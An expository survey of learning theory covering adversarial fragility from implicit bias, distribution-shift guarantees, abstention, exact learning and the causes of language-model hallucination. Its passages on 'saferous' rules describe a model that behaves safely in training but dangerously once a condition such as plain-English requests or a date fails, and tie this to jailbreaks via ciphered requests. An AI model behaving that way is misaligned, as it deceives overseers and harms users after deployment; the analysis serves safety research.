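If every parameter doubles, the output quadruples and no label changes. But the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·N(x))), falls on every example that the network already gets right. Once the network gets all the training examples right, its parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their proportions matter. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved where these proportions settle. As Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, state the theorem, the direction of the parameter vector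 θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The maximum-margin problem is to find the shortest parameter vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A stationary point of this problem satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but is not necessarily a minimum.

In a linear classifier, a change of length r in the input alters the score w·x by at most r‖w‖, so an example with a score of 1 withstands any change shorter than 1/‖w‖. The shortest weights therefore give the most robust classifier. In a two-layer network, short weights do not guarantee that the output changes slowly with the input.

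### Robust networks that training misses

Vardi and colleagues took training points on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network for such points is easy to build, using one neuron per example with a threshold high enough that the neuron responds only near its own example. When the points are exactly at right angles, no change shorter than √d/4 alters the label the network gives to any of them. In 3,072 dimensions, √d/4 is about 14, while any two points are about 78 apart.

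They then proved that the network at every stationary point of the maximum-margin problem is much more fragile. A single vector, a scaled sum of the examples each multiplied by its label, is enough to fool it. Subtracting this vector from any positive example makes the network classify it as negative, and adding it to any negative example does the reverse. If the m examples are reasonably balanced between the classes, the vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/m). When m grows in proportion to d, this bound stays constant, while the tolerance of the hand-built network grows as √d.

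At a stationary point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Shifting an input in the direction of the sum of all the examples therefore causes many small changes to the score that add up, as the small shifts of the 10,000 weak features did.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting point, provided the network learns to classify every training example correctly. The harmful vector depends only on the training data, so it fools every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could produce from that data. This is another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

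However, the theorem severely limits the number of examples. In 3,072 dimensions, it allows 1,024 examples if they are exactly at right angles. Random points are slightly off right angles, which lowers the limit to about eight. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same vector still flipped almost all the labels in data sets much larger than the input dimension. Both the theorem and the experiments concern changes to the training examples, whereas robust error is measured on new ones.

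In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions by requiring near-right angles between clusters of points instead of between individual examples. Each class consists of one or more round clusters, and the training set can contain any number of points from each. For k clusters, gradient flow needs only a little more than k training examples to reach low error on fresh, unperturbed examples. But a change much shorter than the distance between clusters flips the network's answer on such examples. Another two-layer network fits the same data and withstands changes of order √d. This holds at any width, so making a network as large as the law of robustness requires does not by itself make it robust.

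The conditions are still strict at realistic sizes. In 3,072 dimensions, they allow at most nine clusters when the centres are exactly at right angles, each centre is 55 from the origin, and each cluster has a radius of about 1. If each cluster were as wide as the distance from the origin to its centre, even two clusters would need more than a million dimensions. A sharper proof might relax these requirements.

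### A hundred subclasses

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, examined what a fragile network in this setting has learned. They call each cluster a subclass. Suppose there are 100 subclasses, 50 in each class, and the data is rescaled so that their centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. We can then describe an input by its coordinates along the 100 centres, so the centre of the first positive subclass is a 1 followed by 99 zeros.

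One possible network learns only the average of each class. It adds up the 50 positive coordinates and the 50 negative ones, then compares the totals. On the first positive centre the totals are 1 and 0, which gives the right answer. Lowering every positive coordinate by 0.01 and raising every negative one by 0.01 makes both totals 0.5, and any further change in the same direction makes the network wrong. This change has length √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. With K subclasses, the distance from a centre to such a tie is 1/√K.

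A second network learns each subclass separately. It sets negative coordinates to zero and cubes the rest before adding them. After the same change, the positive total is 0.99³, or about 0.97, and the negative total is 50 × 0.01³, or 0.00005. Spreading a change over many coordinates therefore no longer works. The smallest successful attack now moves the input halfway towards a single centre of the other class, a distance of √2/2, or about 0.71. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that no classifier can do better when the two classes have equal numbers of subclasses, because changes of this length make any classifier wrong on at least half of the inputs.

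The maximum-margin problem shows why ReLU networks tend towards the averages. To give every centre a score of 1 on the correct side, the averaging network needs just two neurons and parameters with a squared length of about 28. A network with a separate neuron for each subclass needs a squared length of 200, and adding thresholds raises this further. ReLU neurons need thresholds to be robust, because without them the neurons just add up small changes.

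### How the activation function changes the outcome

Min and Vidal's remedy is to change the activation function. Their neuron raises the ReLU response to the power p and divides it by ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary response by the cosine of the angle between input and weights, raised to the power p − 1. The neuron therefore responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. With p = 1, it is an ordinary ReLU neuron.

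An average of 50 centres points only slightly towards each of them, with a cosine of 0.14. With p = 3, the averaging network therefore needs much larger weights, and their squared length rises from 28 to about 1,414. The robust network, with one neuron per subclass, still has a squared length of 200, which is now the smaller of the two. At p = 2 the two squared lengths are equal.

The early steps of training lead to the same threshold. When the initial weights are very small, neurons first change direction and only later grow. Min and Vidal showed that on a data set made of the subclass centres, each centre of a neuron's own class pulls the neuron with a strength proportional to the cosine between them, raised to the power p − 1. If a neuron has cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 to two such centres, then with p = 1 the pulls are equal, so the 2:1 ratio of the cosines shrinks and the neuron turns towards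 the average of the centres. With p = 2 the pulls are 2:1, which preserves the ratio. With p = 3 they are 4:1, and the neuron turns increasingly towards the nearer centre.

In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved the critical distances of 1/√K and 0.71 for classifiers they had written out by hand. They conjectured that training would find these classifiers and supported this with simulations of ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions. Both halves of the conjecture now have proofs, under somewhat different conditions.

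Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the ReLU half in *Feature Averaging*. They showed that after a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, every neuron's weights are close to the average of the centres of one class. This improves on the maximum-margin results, which describe only the limit of endless training. The authors point out that networks may approach that limit only at a rate of 1/log t, so that halving the remaining gap means squaring the training time. But their proof keeps the second layer fixed and needs the dimension to grow at least as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Constants aside, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions. They say their conditions may not be the tightest possible, and in a simulation with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, the network learned averages.

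In 2025, Min and Vidal proved the other half, that for any p above 2, gradient flow converges to a classifier with close to the best possible robustness without training on adversarial examples. The proof assumes tight clusters with equal numbers of examples, very small initial weights, and a squared-error loss instead of the logistic one.

Frei and colleagues had shown that a robust network exists, but not that a practical procedure could find it from the data. This proof provides such a procedure, so the ReLU network's fragility on this task comes from the implicit bias of its training procedure, not from missing data or a need for excessive computation. The repair did require knowledge of the data, however. In a simulation with 20 clusters, a deeper ReLU network and a network with tanh, another common activation function, both remained fragile.

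### Finer labels

Another remedy for the same failure keeps the activation function unchanged. Li and colleagues labelled each training example with its cluster instead of its class, trained a network to predict the cluster, and added up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. They proved that gradient descent on these labels aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands input changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant.

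The coarseness of the original labels only partly explains the fragility. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly and is still fragile, because each of its neurons mixes its own centre with all the others in its class. Both this network and the robust one fit the finer labels, and gradient descent happens to reach the robust one. The remedy therefore depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent as well as on the added information.

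It also requires someone to know the subclasses. These are obvious when a network sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, but nobody has a complete list of them for "dog" or "harmful request".

### Feature compression

An averaging network uses only one direction per class, although the data contain many. Researchers at the University of Iowa argue that this kind of information loss explains adversarial examples in general. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a hypothesis in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed it into a set of theorems in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, which the machine learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

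Their simplest theorem concerns d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is 55 from the origin and 78 from any other point, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point withstands changes of up to about 39. A linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others at each training point is much less robust. Its weights for each label must be at right angles to the other 3,071 points, which leaves only one direction. The label's own point has length 55 but typically extends only about 1 unit in that direction. A change of a few units is therefore enough to switch the answer, however large d is. The best possible tolerance grows in proportion to √d, so the network's tolerance is about 1/√d of the best possible.

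The fragility comes mostly from requiring the network to output exact ones and zeros. A classifier is correct as long as the right output is the largest. A linear network that scores each label by the dot product of the input with that label's training point meets this weaker condition on all 3,072 points, and it withstands changes of up to about 38. The theorem assumes the exact fit without analysing whether gradient descent would reach it. Gao and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that its predictions match networks they trained. They also extend the analysis to some non-linear networks and report agreement with networks for ImageNet.

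That is reasonable evidence that compression often accompanies fragility, but it does not establish a single root cause. A shorter version from the same group, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), has a more cautious title. The University of Iowa (2026) said the result shows that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data. That goes further than the theorem, because the dot-product network has the same architecture and avoids the problem.

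*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2026) reports a related result for a different kind of compression. It found a tension between robustness and structured compressibility, which a network has when, for example, a few of its neurons dominate. The tension persisted under adversarial training.

### Tests on real images

Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones. Larger values of p made the networks more robust to an adaptive attack and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the mechanism in the proof cannot be the whole explanation. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer preserved more variety within each class. They also tried their activation function on photographs, but only in a small network that classified the output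 of a much larger, already trained one.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) favour an explanation closer to the opposite in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They train a network one layer at a time, with a loss that controls the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. They attribute the resulting robustness to compact classes and to representations that use fewer dimensions in deeper layers. The two explanations may be compatible, since the target ratio is only slightly above 1 and leaves room for variety within a class, but nobody has tested them against each other on the same networks. Ren and colleagues used small, fully connected networks on digits and reduced greyscale photographs, and their main tests, random noise and a one-step attack, provide only weak evidence of robustness.

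The largest networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch were ResNet18s, which are small by current standards. On digits and on CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels were more robust on a two-class task than those trained with two. But ordinary CIFAR-10 training already uses ten labels and still produces very fragile networks, so finer labels evidently solve only part of the problem.

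None of these papers shows a remedy working in a large model, and depth is one obstacle. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey chapter, describes the problem of extending the early-alignment results beyond two layers as widely open. The new activation function is also harder to use in deeper networks. With p = 3, doubling the length of an input multiplies a neuron's response by eight, so signals in a deep network would quickly vanish or explode unless they were rescaled between layers. Min and Vidal had to normalise their inputs even to keep the training of two-layer networks stable.

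## Proofs about changed data: what can be guaranteed outside the training distribution

The proofs about training concern small changes to inputs from a source the network was trained on. When the source changes, the new inputs may be far from the old ones. A guarantee then needs some reason to think that the training data contain information about the new inputs.

### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

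*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains the no-free-lunch theorem with a puzzle. An unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and a learner must predict where it sends 0. If the outputs also run from 0 to 18, then 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations. One nineteenth of them send 0 to any given output, so any prediction is wrong for 18 in 19 of them. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally plausible therefore learns nothing from the data about where the function sends 0.

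Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit the data, though most people would guess the first. If the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as hours wrap round at 12, the second function sends 0 to 9. A standard recommendation in learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, because a member of a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. This does not decide between the two functions, because the first belongs to the class ax + b and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and each class has 361 members. Past experience does not decide between them either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of learning problems, where each solved problem is one observation and the next can still be any function.

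Philosophers know this difficulty from Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" of 1955. As Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald found so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. The date makes the definition of "grue" look contrived, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, needs a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because the word is entrenched in their practices.

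Ebtekar and colleagues give a version for AI safety. For any condition E that holds throughout training and fails in deployment, they call a response "saferous" if E holds and the response is safe, or if E fails and the response is dangerous. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data cannot show which of the two properties the model has learned. The researchers suggest that most jailbreaks can be seen as making such a condition fail. For example, if all the harmful requests in the safety training were in plain English, E could be the condition that a request is in plain English, and a request in cipher would make it fail. Adding more plain-English requests would not help, because which property the model learns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

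### What changes and what stays the same

Guarantees become possible when something about the data stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, as when a classifier trained on daylight photographs is used on pictures taken at night. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, so a message that looked innocent last year may now be a known fraud.

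Label shift matters a great deal when disease rates differ widely. Zech and colleagues studied two hospitals with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without, at both hospitals. A patient with the shadow then has a 72% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and a 6% chance at the second. A model that reports 72% at both is badly wrong at the second, even though the disease looks the same there.

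A developer can correct this without any new labels. Say the model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, and at a third hospital it flags 17% of all patients. Under pure label shift, the disease rate there must be 10%, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17%, and the developer can adjust the model's probabilities to match. But if the third hospital's scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the calculation can give the wrong rate, and the developer may not be able to tell from the unlabelled X-rays.

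### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not need to assume a particular kind of shift. They call the training distribution the source and the new distribution the target. For any classifier h in the class that the learner chooses from,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

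The divergence d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in the class. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

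Suppose that h has a source error of 2% and ½d is 15%. Suppose also that the best joint classifier is wrong on 1% of source inputs and 2% of target inputs, so λ is 3%. The target error of h is then at most 2% + 15% + 3% = 20%.

1. On the source, h is wrong 2% of the time and the joint classifier 1% of the time, so they disagree on at most 3% of inputs.
2. The rate at which they disagree can rise by at most 15 points between source and target, so on the target they disagree on at most 18%.
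3. The joint classifier is wrong on 2% of target inputs, so h is wrong on at most 18% + 2% = 20%.

The developer can measure the source error with a test set and can estimate the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does little better than chance, classifiers in that class can barely distinguish the two distributions. But the estimate needs a correction for sampling error, which grows with the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the correction at 95% confidence is about 68 percentage points. Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so this form of the bound is too loose to be useful for them.

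More data would shrink the correction, but λ can't be estimated from any amount of unlabelled data, because computing a classifier's target error requires the right answers on the target. The example assumed that λ was 3%. If the right answers had changed so that λ was 40%, the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data could be the same, but the bound would be 57%. Ben-David and colleagues state that their result is relative to λ, and that a learner with only source labels cannot hope to succeed when λ is large.

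Saferous behaviour can make the other term, ½d, as large as possible. If the class contains both "safe" and "saferous", the two always agree in training and always disagree once E fails, so ½d is 100% and the bound permits any error. The model may still be safe, because the divergence depends on the worst pair in the class, and the learning algorithm may have had no tendency to choose the dangerous member of that pair.

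### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that these terms cannot be removed in general. They considered the assumptions that the source and target inputs are similar, that some classifier in the class does well on both, and that only covariate shift occurs. If either of the first two is missing, the other assumptions are not sufficient for any algorithm without target labels.

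Two small cases show how this can happen. The first, for dissimilar inputs, adapts an example from Gourdeau and colleagues. Two bits always agree in training, and either might be the one that determines the label. After training, the bits always differ. One of the bits gives the correct label both in training and afterwards, but the learner can only guess which.

Now suppose no single classifier does well on both source and target. For example, the inputs are whole numbers up to a million, even in training and odd afterwards, and every classifier in the class compares the number with a threshold. Even and odd numbers are spread out in the same way, so no threshold can tell source from target. One fixed rule labels every number correctly, so this is covariate shift. But that rule could still give odd numbers the opposite labels to their even neighbours, and nothing the learner has seen would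 reveal it.

In both cases the relationship between inputs and answers never changes. This poses a difficulty for *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model remains usable beyond its training distribution if it has learned a static relationship, such as one produced by a physical mechanism. The paper adds that limited data may lead the model to over-simplify the relationship locally, and this exception accounts for the whole problem in both cases.

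The impossibility results also undermine some natural fixes, such as giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the two tasks look identical to the learner.

Another repair is to train a network whose internal features look the same for source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, 2019) gives a counterexample. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" between −½ and 1½ and "no" elsewhere. A classifier that uses this rule makes no errors on either set. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs makes the two sets identical, with both filling the range from 0 to 1. But "yes" is now the upper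 half for the source and the lower half for the target, so a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target input wrong. The repair reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ from 0 to 100%.

Unlabelled target data provably help under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which a learner with enough unlabelled target inputs needs only the usual number of labelled source examples. But the total number of examples must grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect rule for the target.

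### Assuming that a cause stays fixed

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a learner should use several training environments, such as different hospitals, to find what stays fixed across them. Their method looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. They hope that such features reflect the causes of the right answer, and so should keep working in new environments.

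Their main example is to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as below 5 or not. The researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so predictions based on shape alone can be right only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training pools the two training environments, where colour matches the label 85% of the time and so predicts it better than shape does. The resulting model was about 17% accurate in the test environment.

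The new method can reject colour because colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. The method reached about 67% accuracy on the test, but it depends entirely on colour's reliability differing between environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, the training data would not have shown that colour was the less reliable feature.

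*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how far the idea extends, using a model in which some features keep a fixed relationship to the label and others change with the environment. Unless there are more training environments than changeable features, a linear predictor can rely on changeable features and still meet the condition of being optimal in every training environment. The background of a photograph can vary in hundreds of ways, so a developer might need hundreds of labelled environments.

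The result is worse for non-linear predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed one that almost satisfies the method's condition, because it behaves like the invariant solution on nearly all the training data. On inputs that are different enough, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training. The "saferous" problem therefore recurs in a method designed to prevent it. *WILDS* found that existing methods did not close the gap on natural shifts, which is consistent with these proofs.

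Invariance can also reduce accuracy when the data doesn't change. On the coloured digits, a model that ignores colour is ten percentage points less accurate than one that uses it, as long as colour relates to the label as it did in training.

### Declining to answer

Guarantees require much weaker assumptions about the new inputs if the model may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows an adversary with full knowledge of the training data and the algorithm to choose any new inputs, however different from the training data. The correct answers must still follow one rule from a known class, and the learner must receive the new inputs, without labels, before answering.

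The algorithm first fits a classifier h to the training data. It then searches the class for a dissenter, a classifier that agrees with h on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Either could be right where they disagree, so the algorithm declines to classify those inputs. It repeats the search until no dissenter is left. The true rule also agrees with h on the training data, so if h were wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would be a dissenter and the algorithm would have found it. The algorithm rejects few inputs from the training distribution, because every dissenter nearly always agrees with h there.

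For n training examples, n new inputs and a class of VC dimension v, the model answers at most about √(v/n) of the new inputs wrongly and declines at most about the same share of ordinary inputs, ignoring logarithms. With v = 100 and n = 1,000,000, each limit is about 1%. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the model declines has no comparable limit. In the example with two bits that agree in training and differ afterwards, it would decline everything, which is the correct response.

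The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to models that can abstain. If the class contains every function, then for any new input, some function fits the training data but disagrees with the model's prediction, so the model can answer only on inputs it has already seen. The guarantee is therefore useful only when someone can specify a small class that contains the true function. Searching for functions that disagree also requires finding the best-fitting classifier on data that no classifier fits perfectly, and no efficient method for this is known in general, even for linear classifiers.

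*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) reduces the computation needed by accepting or rejecting the new inputs as a single batch. The algorithm runs a test on the training data and the unlabelled new inputs. If the test passes, the classifier must have low error on the new distribution. If the new inputs come from the training distribution, the test must pass. Otherwise it may fail, even when the shift is harmless.

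Linear classifiers show why the test can be fast. After enough training, the angle between the learned boundary and the true one is small, so they disagree only in a thin wedge between them. If many new inputs fall in that wedge, the classifier will make many errors. The wedge's exact location is unknown, and checking every possible wedge would take too long, so the algorithm checks how many new inputs lie close to the learned boundary and how widely they spread in each direction. Together, these two measurements give an upper limit on how many new inputs any thin wedge can contain.

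This speed requires the training inputs to follow a Gaussian distribution or consist of uniformly random bits, which is a strong assumption. The efficient algorithms cover simple classes such as linear classifiers and decision trees. When no classifier in the class is right on both distributions, the guarantee again includes λ, which the test cannot detect.

### Being right on every input

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning from a distribution is the wrong approach for some tasks. Arithmetic and logical deduction have definite rules, and a system that has learned them should be right on every well-formed input. The paper calls for exact learning, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s for identifying a rule with no errors on any input. A learner that does well on every possible distribution must learn exactly, because if it got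 any input wrong, it would fail on the distribution containing only that input.

They then show that ordinary training data can help very little. Their example uses two rules for comparing a pair of 32-bit numbers. One outputs "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other only if it is strictly greater. Both are linear classifiers on 64 bits, and both output "yes" about half the time. They differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in about 4.3 billion random pairs. Standard theory bounds the error at about 0.1% after a million random examples, ignoring constants. But with fewer than about 2.1 billion examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules. In general, the number of examples needed for inputs of d bits grows as 2^(d/2). For another pair of rules, which differ only on the all-zeros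 input, it grows as 2^d.

The theorem shows only that a learner fails on one of the two tasks, so it might still succeed on the one that matters. György and colleagues rule this out for learners with certain symmetries. Swapping the two numbers and reversing all the labels turns one rule into the other. The order of the inputs and the names of the labels make no difference to how well a standard fully connected network with suitably random starting weights learns. Both rules are therefore equally hard for it, and it needs the exponential number of examples for each. György and colleagues report a similar result for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

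However, a single training example with two equal numbers would tell these rules apart. Random sampling needs exponentially many examples because it rarely produces this case, but a teacher who knows the rule can supply it directly. György and colleagues prove that for a learner that always finds the widest margin, at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to teach any linear classifier on d bits, or 130 examples for the comparison task. But the right examples depend on both the rule and the learner, and they expect the same small set to work very poorly on a neural network.

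Changing what the model learns can also help. In one experiment, a transformer was trained on logic puzzles from one generator and tested on puzzles from another. Earlier work had found that near-perfect accuracy on one generator did not carry over to the other. When the training data spelled out each step of the deduction, accuracy was 100% on the first generator and 99.9% on the second, which is a large improvement but still not exact.

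Confirming exactness is a separate problem. Testing a network on every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 2⁶⁴ runs, about 18 quintillion. A system can avoid the need for such testing by leaving the deduction to conventional software and using learning only to guide the search, so that a bad guess slows the search but does not produce a wrong answer. This works when the problem is stated in formal notation, but if it is stated in ordinary language, a learned component must translate it first, and that component can fail under distribution shift like any other model. György and colleagues cite a translator by Lin and colleagues (2025) that was correct on 76% of familiar problems and 46% of unfamiliar ones.

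The case for exact learning is strongest where a formal rule exists. György and colleagues accept that perfect generalisation is impossible in image or speech recognition, where data alone define the right answer. Most decisions about whether a request is harmful seem closer to these tasks than to arithmetic.

### The structure of natural data

The usual reply to these impossibility results is that the world is not arbitrary. Goldblum and colleagues (2024), quoted by Ebtekar and colleagues, argue that real data sets share "low-complexity structure" with machine learning models, and that this is why one kind of model can do well in many areas. If so, a learner has good reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic alternative.

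Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the pattern, but they ask what makes a rule simple. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the rule, and an argument from past success is again subject to the no-free-lunch theorem. They respond by comparing a learner only with rivals that someone could build. They analyse Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines the predictions of all possible programs and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. The programs can use all the information already available, so a rule that is easy to look up counts as short.

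They prove that this method's total loss exceeds any rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that is built into the rival but not into the method. Loss here is the logarithm of one over the probability assigned to what actually happens. Nobody can create such information from nothing, so no realistic learner can do much better. The theorem does not guarantee that the predictions will be right. The full method also requires unlimited computation, so no computer can run it.

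In the safety example, a preference for short programs gives some protection, but how much depends on the length of the condition E. If stating E takes 30 extra bits, the saferous rule starts with about a billionth of the weight of the safe one, and training data that fit both equally leave that ratio unchanged. But some conditions are short, and "the request is in plain English" or "the date is before 2027" may take very few bits to state. The bound also limits only the total loss over a sequence of predictions, so it can permit a single disastrous error. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the guarantee on the number of mistakes fails for a specially constructed sequence.

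Even so, the ideal method could help researchers tell whether a failure comes from the data or the learning algorithm. For example, image classifiers sometimes recognise water birds by the water behind them. Ebtekar and colleagues propose asking whether Solomonoff induction would make the same mistake from the same data. If so, the data are at fault, and the developers should work out what they know about birds that the data leave out. If not, a better general-purpose algorithm could in principle fix the problem. In practice, researchers could only estimate what Solomonoff induction would do.

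*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) goes further and builds a safety guarantee on a Bayesian prior, a set of starting weights for the possible explanations of the data. Training should bring the predictor as close as possible to the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data. The same posterior defines both the training target and the deployment behaviour that the theorem assesses. Generalising from training to deployment therefore becomes an optimisation problem, which more computation can address. The method also rules out training the predictor on the consequences of its own predictions.

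The guarantee is therefore relative to the posterior rather than to the truth. It covers harm from hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, adversarial queries, prompt injection, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If someone engineers the prior or the data collection, the posterior itself could lead the system to cause harm even if the predictor matches it perfectly.

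## Proofs about language models: false statements, refusals and filters

The proofs so far concern models that label inputs. Language models write text, and one of their failures is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something plausible but false. A theory now covers the cause of hallucination, its rate and a possible remedy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text, creates such errors, and that the way developers grade models afterwards makes them persist.

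### From writing text to judging it

Pretraining produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. To show that false statements don't depend on false training data, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Even then, the result is not obvious, because a model can avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reproducing passages from its training text.

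The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked uniformly at random. Any base model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

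share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training distribution it would accept.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. When it accepts a falsehood, that falsehood makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, hence the factor of 2. When it rejects valid statements that make up a share s of the training distribution, they make up s/2 of the judging task. If δ is small, statements below the threshold make up about the same share s of the model's output. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of that share must be false.

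For example, the training examples might happen to omit one person's birthday, although text about this person always gives it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every reply, including the right date, and is wrong half the time. No reply is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 99.7%.

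A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But all of its output and none of the training distribution would be above the threshold, so δ would be 1 and the bound would be negative. The theorem allows such a model, but pretraining discourages it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. A model with a large δ could therefore reduce its loss by simply rescaling those probabilities, and training should make that adjustment if the model is flexible enough.

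For the same reason, adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A base model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of that text did. The people who wrote down birthdays knew them, so the model learns to answer as readily as they did, without having all of their information.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. They use an estimator due to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and a calibrated base model will guess.

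The exact theorem subtracts 2/364, δ and a correction for chance of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20% with 100 million examples, so the bound is close to the best possible. Few of the other theorems about learning give numbers this usable at realistic sizes. However, the theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and applying it requires counting how often each fact appears.

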